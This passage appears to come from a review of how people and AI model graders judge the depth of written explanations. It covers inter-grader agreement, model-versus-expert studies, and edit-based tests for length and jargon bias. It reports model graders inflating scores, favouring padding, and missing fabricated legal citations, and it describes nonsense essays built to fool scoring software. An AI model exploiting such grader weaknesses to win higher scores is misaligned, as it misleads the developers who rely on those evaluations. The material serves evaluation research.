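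One expert rejected a claim that blood thinners break down clots. A crowdworker would generally have checked the claim against the documents supplied with the answer, which might not have covered it.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, though. The two groups read different answers to different questions. The experts' form asked directly about factual errors and missing aspects, but not about conciseness. The experts also had to give reasons, which averaged 174 words, while the crowdworkers' reasons were optional and averaged 46. A longer comment has more room to mention accuracy. Experts very plausibly notice more errors than crowdworkers, but the difference between 36 and 20 doesn't measure how many more.

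Experts can also reward coverage. One expert compared two answers to the question of why people go bald on top. The first gave a hormonal cause and added sun exposure and other environmental factors, while the second described a single theory. The expert preferred the first because it covered both kinds of cause, but also commented that 95% of cases come from an inherited condition, which means the environmental factors could have mattered in only a small share of cases.

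### Why graders disagree

Some disagreement between graders is due to error. A grader who doesn't know why water boils sooner on a mountain might accept a false explanation about oxygen, and a tired grader might overlook the mistake. Choosing graders who know the subject, giving them more time and adding a second grader all reduce this disagreement. Training graders to use a rubric helps less, because it doesn't teach them the subject.

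Graders can also apply different standards to the same quality. Two people may agree that an answer should explain the mechanism, but only one accepts "low pressure makes boiling easier" as an explanation. Training and anchor answers should help most with this kind of disagreement, because the graders can discuss that sentence and agree on a verdict. If one grader is consistently stricter, a statistical adjustment can correct for it afterwards.

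The hardest disagreements to remove come from differences in what graders value. Someone who wants a complete answer and someone who wants a brief one can read the same two explanations and choose differently without either making a mistake. In Xu and colleagues' study, two physics experts compared explanations of how a loudspeaker produces many frequencies at once, one of which used an analogy with ocean waves. One expert rejected that explanation because ocean waves and sound waves move in different ways, while the other chose it because the picture made the idea easier to follow.

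A developer can make such graders agree by training them on which quality to prefer. But the developer is then deciding what readers need, and higher agreement is not evidence that the decision was right. The decision is easier to defend if the developer states the benchmark's intended audience.

Even experts sometimes disagree. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three communication experts each made 1,050 ratings. They mostly agreed, but the paper considers their remaining disagreements reasonable and advises against treating expert labels as the truth.

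Experts also differ in what they include. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts wrote their own long answers to questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. Their answers agreed fully or partly in 83.2% of cases, and often made different points that didn't contradict each other. A grader using one of these answers as the reference could mark down another expert's answer for leaving things out.

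### Grading newer and longer answers

Hwang and colleagues asked five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics, to rank research reports from systems such as OpenAI's Deep Research and Perplexity. Each of the 200 sets had three reports on the same question, and two experts ranked the reports in each set, with ties allowed.

The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of the pairs. This measure is strict because it counts a disagreement whenever only one expert called a tie. Hwang and colleagues say that giving half credit in those cases raises agreement to 82.9%. But half credit could raise it to at most 77.5%, because it can add no more than half of the missing 45 points. The 82.9% figure fits full credit better, which would mean the experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of pairs.

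Agreement among the experts was also substantially higher for three systems of clearly different quality than for all six, several of which were similar in quality. Low agreement can therefore reflect similar answers rather than careless graders. As models improve and make fewer obvious mistakes, experts may well agree less often about which answer is better.

In smaller studies, Hwang and colleagues had the experts rate separate qualities as well as rank the reports. One expert's rankings mainly followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's depended much more on whether the citations supported the claims. The experts had the same instructions, so this is fairly direct evidence that they valued different things.

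Agreement can be higher on other kinds of writing. For *RAVEL* (2026), 36 people with training in writing scored texts by language models. Two of them scored each text, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. Each grader saw all nine texts written to the same instruction, which probably helped them grade consistently. The five graders who had agreed best with the others rechecked the grades before release. Rechecking catches mistakes, but it can also overrule graders who had good reasons for a minority view.

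### Whether narrower questions help

Graders who weigh qualities differently might agree more if asked about one quality at a time. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CQA-Eval* with six doctors as graders and 300 answers to patients' questions. Each answer came from a doctor, GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. The graders judged correctness, relevance and whether the answer communicated risks, sometimes for the whole answer and sometimes for one sentence at a time.

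| Quality | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

The figures are values of Randolph's kappa, which assumes that graders guessing at random would use every grade equally often. It can therefore be high when nearly all the sentences are correct, even if the graders would struggle to spot a false one. The two figures for sentences come from different ways of combining the grades.

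Bologna and colleagues suggest that graders can usually judge whether a sentence is correct from that sentence alone. Relevance depends on how several pieces of text fit together, and judging risks means noticing what the answer leaves out. Judging depth involves both difficulties, because a grader has to see whether the sentences form a chain of causes and notice when a link is missing. Grading sentence by sentence would probably help graders check an explanation's facts but not judge its depth.

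Rubric criteria are narrower still, but doctors disagree about those too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined 60,896 verdicts by 186 doctors on whether answers from the medical benchmark met single criteria. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. With about two verdicts per case, this is roughly how often any two doctors disagreed, and it is similar to the rate for Xu and colleagues' experts on whole answers. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but a yes-or-no criterion doesn't guarantee agreement.

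Graders sometimes agree because the material is easy to grade. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two people rated text that a model had extracted from court judgments. They gave identical ratings between 64.3% and 100% of the time, depending on which quality they were rating, and were within one point at least 89% of the time. Most of the text received top marks, so the figures are weak evidence of whether the two would agree on a poor answer. They gave identical ratings least often on whether the model had stated the legal issue at the right level of generality, a quality closer to depth than clarity of language is.

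### Whether an overall score means anything

Xu and colleagues conclude that an overall score isn't meaningful. They are partly right, since one grader's score mixes the quality of the answer with that person's preferences. If two experts disagree about the ocean-wave analogy, there may be no correct overall verdict.

But the conclusion is too strong for their results. Two experts agreed about 80% of the time, so their overall preferences must have had a good deal in common, much as the graders in the 1961 essay study shared a core of agreement. Xu and colleagues also cite the failure of automatic measures trained on overall preferences, but that is evidence about those measures, and a better grader could succeed.

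The study can't show that separate scores are more reliable, because the experts gave only one overall choice and an explanation for it. Bologna and colleagues' results suggest that separate scoring helps with some qualities but leaves others almost as uncertain. The main reason to score depth separately is validity. A grader may prefer an answer for its clarity or accuracy, so a developer can't tell from an overall preference whether the explanation is deep.

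Overall preferences are more useful for comparing systems across many questions. Differences in taste partly cancel out when several experts judge hundreds of answers, provided the experts resemble the intended readers. Hwang and colleagues recommend overall rankings for this purpose and separate human ratings for testing a measure of a particular quality.

### Time and cost

Separate ratings are expensive, especially for long answers. The costs per task below are estimates based on reported times and hourly pay, except for the fixed fees that Xu and colleagues and *RAVEL* report.

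| Study | One expert's task | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bologna and colleagues | Rate one whole answer on three qualities | 4 minutes | $1.70 |
| Bologna and colleagues | Rate six of its sentences instead | 8 minutes | $3.20 |
| Xu and colleagues | Choose between two answers and explain why | 15–30 minutes | $3.25 |
| *RAVEL* | Score nine texts | Not reported | $10 |
| Hwang and colleagues | Rank three reports | 45–50 minutes | $25 |
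| Hwang and colleagues | Rank them and rate separate qualities | 90 minutes | $47 |

Xu and colleagues' fee works out at $6.50 to $13 an hour, which may help explain why so few candidates stayed. Bologna and colleagues found that grading three sentences per answer gave results close to grading six, at about half the cost. That works for grading correctness, but three sentences taken from an explanation could easily miss the link that makes it deep.

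At Hwang and colleagues' rates, having two experts rank all 200 sets of reports would take about 320 hours and cost nearly $10,000. Their studies of separate qualities covered only 20 and 25 questions. Developers therefore have the least human evidence on particular qualities such as depth, where they most need it to check a model grader.

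## How closely model graders match human graders

Because expert grading is expensive, developers usually have people grade a sample, compare a model's grades with theirs, and let the model grade the rest. The results vary widely. On one legal exam, a model gave 85 points out of 100 to a judgment that the official examiners gave 8. In a medical benchmark, a model matched doctors slightly better than the doctors matched one another.

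### Choosing the better of two explanations

In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested automatic graders on 7,323 pairs of answers to 1,618 questions. The English questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" and the Chinese ones from exam papers, and every question had a reference answer that experts had checked. Two people labelled each pair, drawn from a group of ten with some background in the relevant subjects. They identified the key points in the reference answer and chose the answer that contained more of them, or declared a tie. Cohen's kappa between the two labellers was about 0.65.

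One question is why drinking more doesn't make the pain of a kidney stone worse. According to the reference, the extra urine helps push the stone out of the ureter, the tube from the kidney to the bladder. One answer says that the ureter swells to carry the extra fluid, which keeps the stone from getting stuck. The other says that drinking does make the pain worse and describes the writer's time in hospital. The first answer wins because it is closer to the reference.

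To set a human baseline, the team had three more graders, all with doctorates, judge pairs using the same instructions. They chose the labelled verdict 79.9% of the time, averaged across the two languages. GPT-5, the best automatic method, chose it 62.5% of the time.

The model graders were especially bad at recognising ties. GPT-4o did this best in the main test, but it declared a tie in only 9.2% of the English pairs and 14.6% of the Chinese pairs that people had called ties. Ties explain only part of the gap, since o1-mini's accuracy rose only from 60.9% to 65.8% when Fan and colleagues left them out. The graders also misidentified key points and overlooked irrelevant or false material. For example, GPT-4o marked down an answer about how police find fugitives because the answer mentioned credit cards. GPT-4o wrote that the reference had described these as ineffective, but the reference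 printed in the paper doesn't mention them.

Some errors came from failing to follow instructions rather than from poor judgment. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, rose from 49.6% to 59.7% on the English pairs when the prompt told it to put its verdict between two tags. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the same pairs fell from 59.6% to 2.7% at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. Random guessing would get about a third of the pairs right, so the model almost certainly failed to give a usable verdict most of the time.

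The choice of answers also limits how far the result applies to current models. Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the model answers, and both are very weak by today's standards. The team chose them because people would have struggled to tell stronger models' answers apart, so the human figure of 79.9% might fall a long way on answers from current models. The labels come from matching points to a reference, so LFQA-E mainly tests how well graders measure coverage.

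### Grading legal reasoning

Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts, have to write a judgment on an invented case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the 2025 exam, and the official committee graded their judgments. GPT-4o then graded the same judgments using the official criteria and a correct legal analysis.

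| Model that wrote the judgment | Substance, out of 90 (committee / GPT-4o) | Style, out of 10 (committee / GPT-4o) | Total (committee / GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 / 80 | 7 / 8 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 / 82 | 7 / 8 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 / 77 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 85 |

GPT-4o's style scores were close to the committee's for two of the three judgments, but its substance scores were far off for all three. The largest disagreement was over the use of legal provisions, worth 30 points, where the committee gave every judgment 0 and GPT-4o gave every judgment 28. The judgments cited articles that don't exist and applied real ones to the wrong issues. They had looked sound to the committee too, until it read them more closely.

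Three judgments and one grader are a tiny sample, and GPT-4o is an old model. The committee probably knew that models had written the judgments, because the models took the exam after the human candidates, and it may have graded them more harshly as a result. But ordinary differences between examiners can't explain a gap of 51 to 77 points, and citing a nonexistent article is an error regardless of who wrote the judgment.

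Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, used much newer graders. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to reason through them under three prompts. Three senior law students and three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then compared its reasoning with the court's on 22 cases. For each of four legal steps, the graders noted whether it was present and rated how comprehensive it was from 1 to 5.

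On comprehensiveness, the models agreed with one another much more than the students did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students). But each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average, from 0.16 for Claude to 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that model graders are reliable but not a valid substitute for people. However, the models weren't reliable on conciseness, where alpha was 0.08 among the models and 0.11 among the students.

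The low correlations are weaker evidence against the models than they look, because the students' ratings were so noisy. Suppose that each rating is the true quality plus an independent error, and that one student's ratings have a reliability of 0.09. The average of three students then has a reliability of

(3 × 0.09) / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

A grader who knew the true quality of every answer would correlate with that average at the square root of 0.23, or about 0.48. GPT-5.5's 0.33 is about two-thirds of that limit. The limit is a rough estimate and may be somewhat higher, since alpha also falls when one student is stricter than another. Even so, an excellent grader could not have matched these students closely.

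Raina and colleagues attribute the students' low alpha to the narrow range of their ratings, most of which were 4 or 5. The students' ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time. All three students and all three models ranked the prompts in the same order. People and models therefore agreed about which prompt worked best on average, but not about which individual answers were best.

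The students and the model graders also disagreed about where the reasoning was weakest. The students found the most serious problems in the last step, which asks whether a restriction on speech was necessary in a democratic society. For two of the three prompts, the models gave their lowest ratings to the step before it, which asks whether the restriction had a legitimate aim. In one case, about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner in Turkey, the court accepted that prison staff couldn't reasonably check large numbers of pages for outside messages. GPT-5.4's answers missed this point. To grade such an answer correctly, a grader has to notice that the reason is missing even though all four steps are present.

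### Checking one medical criterion at a time

The favourable medical result comes from HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI built from 5,000 realistic health conversations. Doctors wrote separate criteria for each conversation, and each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. For instance, an answer gains 7 points if it "states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. A model grader applies the criteria, and the points are totalled in the same way as in ResearchRubrics when no partial credit is given.

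Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used HealthBench to audit AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. In September 2026 they sent 3,611 of the benchmark's questions to Google, and GPT-4.1 judged the resulting overviews against 41,180 criteria. The team had no clinical expertise, so they relied on the HealthBench developers' check of the same grader, which they also repeated. On 3,000 examples that doctors had graded, GPT-4.1's agreement with the doctors was a macro-F1 of 0.707, compared with 0.681 among the doctors themselves.

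The difference between 0.707 and 0.681 is small enough to treat the two as equal. That is a good result for GPT-4.1, which costs far less than a doctor and was already an old model by the time of the audit. But both figures allow for a lot of disagreement. And criteria like the one about antibiotics test whether an answer makes a particular statement, so the result suggests that GPT-4.1 can find such statements about as consistently as doctors can, but not that it can recognise a good causal explanation.

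The check also used answers from HealthBench rather than AI Overviews. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. These scores are trustworthy only if GPT-4.1 grades a search summary as well as it grades a chatbot's reply. Random errors would largely cancel out over 41,180 verdicts, but consistently strict or lenient grading would skew the scores.

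### Comparing research reports and ideas

For *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) needed thousands of judgments on research ideas and reports that models had written. This was far more than experts could supply, so they used GPT-5.5 as the grader. To check its judgments, they recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and expertise in computer science or AI. Each person compared one pair of reports, and five people judged each pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. GPT-5.5 also chose the report that most experts preferred in 8 of the 10 pairs.

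With only 10 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's agreement with experts runs from 54% to 80%. That range includes the 58% agreement among experts, so the study doesn't show that GPT-5.5 agrees with experts more than they agree with one another. The result does make it unlikely that GPT-5.5 is much worse than a typical expert at this task.

In a similar comparison, *Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems that propose research ideas. Two researchers ranked the proposals on 10 topics for novelty, significance, feasibility, clarity and likely effectiveness, and could declare ties. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same proposals in pairs. The models' verdicts exactly matched a researcher's in 63.7% to 65.0% of comparisons, but the two researchers' verdicts matched each other in only 44.0%.

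Most of this advantage comes from ties. In 46% of comparisons, one researcher declared a tie and the other chose a winner. The two researchers chose opposite winners in only 10% of comparisons, and a model and a researcher did so in 7.3% to 10.0%. If only opposite winners count as disagreement, the models agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other.

Neither study measured the depth of explanations. Graders can prefer a report because its idea is more promising or its experiments worked, and a proposal can be novel without explaining anything well.

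### Scores for depth itself

Some benchmarks give depth its own score. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) grades reports that advise investors on whether to buy a company's shares. It defines analytical depth as explaining why something happened, distinguishing causes from correlations, considering other explanations, and telling investors what to conclude under different conditions. It scores coverage separately, as "comprehensiveness".

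This definition is close to Hitchcock and Woodward's. The grading prompt lowers the grade of a report that has only shallow causal links and no "sensitivity analysis", which answers a "what if" question by calculating how a forecast would change if one of its assumptions changed. The rule could also favour reports that add a table of scenarios without explaining what drives them.

Eight experts graded reports by four AI systems on eight companies, with at least two experts for each report. Across pairs of reports, GPT-5 matched the experts' grades 80.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 53.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 31.2%. These figures combine depth with comprehensiveness, coherence and the quality of the report's assumptions. Agreement could therefore be much better on one quality than on another, and the 80.0% doesn't measure how well GPT-5 judges depth alone.

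Haque and colleagues used GPT-5 as their main grader to compare the AI systems with professional analysts. On a scale from 1 to 4, it gave one firm's analysts 3.73 for depth and the best AI system 3.00. For a second firm, it gave the analysts 2.28 and the best AI system 2.24. But the experts had checked GPT-5's grading only on reports by AI systems, so it may have graded the analysts' reports less accurately.

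*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) rates research reports from 1 to 5 on five qualities, one of which, "depth and completeness", combines depth with coverage. This score rose more than the others when the researchers added a step that checked the system's research plan. They took this as a sign of richer analysis, but a better plan could equally have raised the score by making the reports more complete.

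### Whether model graders are lenient

In the Polish exam, GPT-4o inflated the score of the worst judgment most. It gave GPT-4.1's judgment 51 points more than the committee did, Claude's 60 more and Bielik's 77 more. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every score would not correct this, because GPT-4o barely distinguished the better judgments from the worse ones. For example, subtracting the average excess, about 63 points, would leave GPT-4.1 with 25 points and Bielik with 22, while the committee gave them 37 and 8.

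Other model graders are stricter than people. GPT-5.1 was stricter than doctors on the Chinese medical cases in ClinConsensus. In the human rights study, Claude Opus 4.7 rated conciseness an average of 0.54 points lower than the students did, DeepSeek V4 Pro rated it 0.44 higher, and GPT-5.5 was within 0.01. Leniency therefore depends on the model and the task, so developers have to measure it each time.

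Agnoli and colleagues also used a small model called HallOumi to judge whether the pages cited in an AI Overview supported its statements. In a sample of 100 statements, its judgments differed from those of human coders on 19 and were stricter on 16 of those. Consistent errors are easier to correct, and because most of these went the same way, the team could estimate what share of the statements people would have accepted.

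Model graders can also match human graders on average while being too lenient on the hardest part of an answer. On average, GPT-5.5 rated comprehensiveness almost exactly as high as the students did. But Raina and colleagues report that the model graders overrated the step about whether a restriction was necessary, which required the court to weigh practical concerns against free speech. A developer who compared only average scores would miss this leniency in the part of the answer where shallow reasoning matters most.

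### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between favourable and unfavourable results comes from the people rather than the models.

| Study | What the grader decides | Best model's agreement with people | People's agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Better answer, or a tie | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| Artiles and colleagues | Better report | 68% | 58% |
| Ma and colleagues | Better proposal on one quality, or a tie | 65.0% | 44.0% |
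| Agnoli and colleagues | Whether an answer meets a criterion | 0.707 (macro-F1) | 0.681 (macro-F1) |

In the three studies that report percentages, the best models matched people between 62.5% and 68% of the time, while people matched each other between 44.0% and 79.9% of the time. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because two of the studies allowed ties and the 79.9% compares new graders with existing labels. Still, the models look worse than people in LFQA-E and better in the other two studies mainly because people agreed with each other much more in LFQA-E. The same effect appears in ResearchRubrics, whose model graders had a slightly higher macro-F1 than GPT-4.1 had on HealthBench but looked poor compared with a much higher estimate for people.

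Human graders probably agreed more in LFQA-E because they had a reference answer, followed a fixed procedure for using it, and had to pass a trial before starting. The experts who compared research reports had no reference, and each saw only one pair. A developer can therefore make the same model look better or worse than human graders by changing how carefully those graders prepare.

Narrow criteria help too. The Polish criterion for legal provisions was whether a judgment used existing, necessary and applicable laws, so GPT-4o had to check every citation and decide whether it belonged. A criterion that named the correct article and what it prohibits would have given it something specific to look for, as HealthBench's criteria do. In the human rights study, the models agreed with the students on whether a step was present 96% to 98% of the time. Nearly every step was present, so a grader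 that always answered yes would have done about as well, and the high agreement is not clear evidence of better grading than a correlation of 0.33.

Narrow criteria may increase agreement between model and human graders without measuring depth. For example, graders can agree more often if the rubric covers only whether an explanation mentions air pressure, and not whether it shows why air pressure matters.

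LFQA-E doesn't show a clear pattern by subject, though the two discouraging studies in law might suggest that subject matters. On its Chinese questions, GPT-4o was right 62.0% of the time in geography and 46.1% in law, while Llama 3.1 70B did the opposite, with 41.5% in geography and 62.6% in law. The Chinese set averages only about 200 pairs per subject, so some of these differences could be chance. Law may still be hard because a fluent judgment can cite a real-looking article that doesn't exist.

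Newer graders did only modestly better in these studies. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 5 points on LFQA-E but did slightly worse, at 68.9% against 70.0%, on the answers that Xu and colleagues' experts had compared. Neither did much better there than always choosing the longer answer. The old GPT-4.1 did well on HealthBench, while GPT-5.5 agreed only weakly with the law students. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both date from 2025 but differed by almost 50 points on the financial reports, so the choice of model can matter more than how new it is. These graders are all older than the GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models that Han and Kim tested, so the results may understate how well the best current models grade.

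### How a grader can match people and still be wrong

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another just by being more consistent than any one person, even if it understands nothing they don't. Suppose experts compare two reports, and each expert independently has a 70% chance of choosing report A. Two experts both choose A 49% of the time and both choose B 9% of the time, so they agree 58% of the time. A grader that always chooses A agrees with each expert 70% of the time. These rates are close to the 58% and 68% that Artiles and colleagues found.

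This calculation is the same whether people prefer report A because it is deeper, longer or more confident. Suppose that graders compare the two explanations of why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and 70% choose the false one about oxygen over the true one about vapour pressure because it sounds more familiar. A model that always chooses the oxygen explanation would agree with the graders 70% of the time and would look better than a human grader. A model that always chooses the true explanation would agree with them only 30% of the time, and a developer would probably reject it.

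Adding more graders of the same kind would make this worse. The majority would choose the story about oxygen almost every time, so the model that makes the same mistake would appear nearly perfect. Graders who know the subject are less likely to make this mistake, though they can still share a preference for answers that sound professional.

Reasons that someone else can check are better evidence than agreement alone. The Polish study has only three judgments, but the committee named its objections and a lawyer can check whether an article exists, so the study is fairly convincing evidence that GPT-4o graded those judgments badly. The human rights study has far more ratings and better models, but the ratings alone don't show whether the students or the models were right. When a model and an expert disagree about an explanation, a developer can learn more by having a second expert check who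 was right than by counting it as the model's error.

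## Experiments that change the answer to test the grader

Two explanations being compared usually differ in several ways. The deeper one is often longer too, with more technical words and a more confident tone. If people and a model grader both pick it, their agreement doesn't show which of these qualities either responded to. An experiment can test this by changing one of them in an answer and grading it again.

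Experimenters can edit an answer in two directions. They can keep the content and change the length, jargon, format or tone, in which case a grade for depth should barely move. Or they can keep the length and style and damage the content, in which case the grade should fall. For the explanation of why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, the edits might look like this:

| Edit | Example | Depth grade should |
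|---|---|---|
| Add length | Repeat in other words that mountain air pushes less | Stay the same |
| Add jargon | Replace "the vapour's push" with "the saturated vapour pressure" | Stay the same |
| Add confidence | Begin with "As every physicist knows" | Stay the same |
| Remove the mechanism | Replace the part about vapour with "Altitude strongly affects the point at which water boils" | Fall |
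| Break a link | Write that heating the water weakens the vapour's push | Fall |

A grader needs to pass both the tests where the grade should stay the same and the tests where it should change, since one that gives every answer a 3 would pass all of the first kind. The sizes of the effects matter too. If padding raises a grade by 0.6 points on a five-point scale and removing the mechanism lowers it by 0.4, a padded answer with no mechanism would get a higher grade than a short answer that has one.

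It is hard to edit an answer so that only its depth changes. Removing the mechanism shortens the answer, so the experimenter has to add filler to restore the length, and the filler itself may lower the grade.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

The best-known experiments of this kind used people as the graders. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes how Weisberg and colleagues ran them in 2008. Participants read about a psychological finding and rated an explanation of it. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates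 the finding.

Some participants read versions that also claimed brain scans trace the effect to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. This claim adds nothing to the explanation, because it doesn't explain why those circuits would produce the mistake. The experiment combined both kinds of edit, because the bad explanations had no mechanism and the neuroscience added only jargon.

Weisberg and colleagues tested 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the bad ones. Adding neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and the students, but not to the experts. The experts liked the good explanations less when they included neuroscience.

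Väth and colleagues repeated the test online with 430 people, who rated explanations from −3 to +3. Good explanations averaged 0.89. Bad ones, which were restatements without the mechanism, averaged 0.20, only 0.69 points lower on a scale that spans six. Even some experienced academics gave the restatements a 2 or a 3.

Expertise again changed the effect of the neuroscience. In the team's regression, a real mechanism roughly doubled the odds of a higher rating. The irrelevant neuroscience also roughly doubled the odds for people whose highest qualification was a high school diploma, but it cut them by about 40% for lecturers and professors in neuroscience and related fields. These figures are approximate because they assume that the effect changes steadily from one level of education to the next. Unlike the 2008 study, this one found no clear sign that neuroscience helped bad explanations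 more than good ones.

The 18 findings also differed from one another about as much as good explanations differed from bad ones. A classroom version tested a single finding on 887 students over many years, and the pattern settled only after about 400 ratings. Anyone who tests a grader this way needs many questions, since one or two could easily give the wrong impression.

Adding a sentence about the brain also makes an explanation longer. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, a 2015 follow-up by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, found that length and neuroscience independently raised satisfaction. Pictures seem to matter much less. Michael et al. (2013) combined an earlier study with ten experiments of their own and concluded that a brain image has little or no influence on whether people agree with an article.

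*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites studies in which people also preferred explanations with more causes and explanations that gave the phenomenon an empty label. "The altitude effect" would be an empty label in "Water boils sooner on mountains because of the altitude effect."

Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found that neuroscience in an explanation has a mild effect on laypeople's ratings. Even a mild effect is a problem for anyone who uses lay ratings as the standard for a model grader.

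### Nonsense essays

Older software for scoring student essays failed a more extreme version of the test. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built BABEL, a program that turns a few keywords into a grammatical essay with no meaning. That year, The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that a commercial scoring product gave a BABEL essay about privacy 5.4 out of 6.

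That kind of software relied heavily on measurable features, such as length and uncommon words, that tend to go with good writing when students write in earnest, so it could agree well with examiners. BABEL generated essays that had these features but were not good, and studies of agreement on ordinary essays would not have included any like them.

The Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE, later developed a filter to detect essays generated by BABEL. The filter recognises text from that one generator, so it doesn't make the scores a better measure of argument.

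Today's model graders would very probably reject BABEL's prose, because they can follow its meaning. A fair test would be a fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the reason, like Weisberg and colleagues' restatements.

### Padding and style with model graders

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports an early test that changed little besides the length of the answers. The researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each preferred the longer version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in 2.

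*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) showed that asking a model for shorter or longer answers can change how often a GPT-4 grader picks them. GPT-4 Turbo answered a set of instructions normally, then with a request to be concise, and then with a request to be detailed. The grader compared the concise and detailed answers with the normal ones. The concise answers won 22.9% of the time and the detailed ones 64.3%. Some of that gap may be fair, because a more detailed answer can also contain more useful information.

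Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, describe a 2024 study by Chiang and Lee that used questions needing no calculation. GPT-4 tended to prefer long answers with unnecessary working to short answers, even when the long answer was wrong and the short one right.

Newer graders have similar trouble when style and correctness conflict. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 model graders choose between answers in 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets. One of these, RM-Bench, tests whether graders can look past style. In the pairs sampled from it, the answer labelled better was usually shorter and plainer.

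The team also had each grader compare the answers on 87 qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. They used part of each dataset to learn how much weight to give each quality, and tested the new weights on the rest. This raised agreement with the datasets' labels by an average of 5.49 percentage points, but only 3.99 points without RM-Bench. These averages imply a gain of between 29 and 30 points on RM-Bench, so before the reweighting, the average grader must have failed to choose the better answer in at least 29% of that dataset's pairs.

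The corrected graders may not have become good at spotting errors, because a rule that always picked the shorter, plainer answer would also do very well on pairs like these. The 21 graders included some very small models and none from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the best current graders may do better.

The graders in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* were good at ignoring style but missed most of the edits that mattered, so a developer also has to remove some mechanisms from explanations and check whether the grader detects the change.

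### Estimating length bias without editing answers

Researchers who already have thousands of graded pairs can look for length bias with a regression. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out a general framework for this at the UK AI Security Institute. For a choice between answers A and B, their model is roughly

log-odds of choosing A = (effect of the two systems) + (grader's tendency to pick the first answer) + (grader's length slope) × (length of A − length of B)

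Log-odds are another way to write a probability. A value of 0 means 50%, 0.2 means 55% and 0.8 means 69%. Each grader gets its own length slope, so researchers can compare a model's slope with a person's.

Suppose a person's slope is 0.1 in log-odds for every 100 tokens (short pieces of text) and a model's is 0.4. If A is 200 tokens longer and the answers are otherwise evenly matched, the person picks A 55% of the time and the model picks it 69% of the time. Dubois and colleagues also recommend deciding which differences are too small to matter. A common cut-off is 0.18 in log-odds, or about 4.5 percentage points either side of 50%. These two graders differ by 0.6 in log-odds when A is 200 tokens longer, which is well above that cut-off.

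These slopes are invented, and Dubois and colleagues also simulated all of their data, so their paper provides a method but doesn't estimate how biased real graders are.

In their simulated example, they conclude from a positive slope that the model favours longer answers regardless of quality, but the regression can't show this. It controls for which two systems wrote the answers, but not for how good each answer is. If a system's longer answers are also its deeper ones, a grader that scored only depth would produce a positive slope too.

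Comparing the model's slope with a person's helps somewhat, because both graders read the same answers. But a steeper slope could mean either that the model favors length or that it credits explanations the person missed. A regression is an easy way to find a grader that may favor length, and an experiment with edited answers can then test whether it does.

### Depth, detail and elaboration

The same problem makes it hard to tell whether graders reward depth. One question in Cao and colleagues' collection asks why the second batch of pancakes browns faster than the first. The shorter of the two answers is that the pan is already hot. The longer one covers leftover heat, leftover batter or oil, and the type of pan. All 21 graders judged the longer answer to have more "explanatory depth", and the dataset labels it the better answer.

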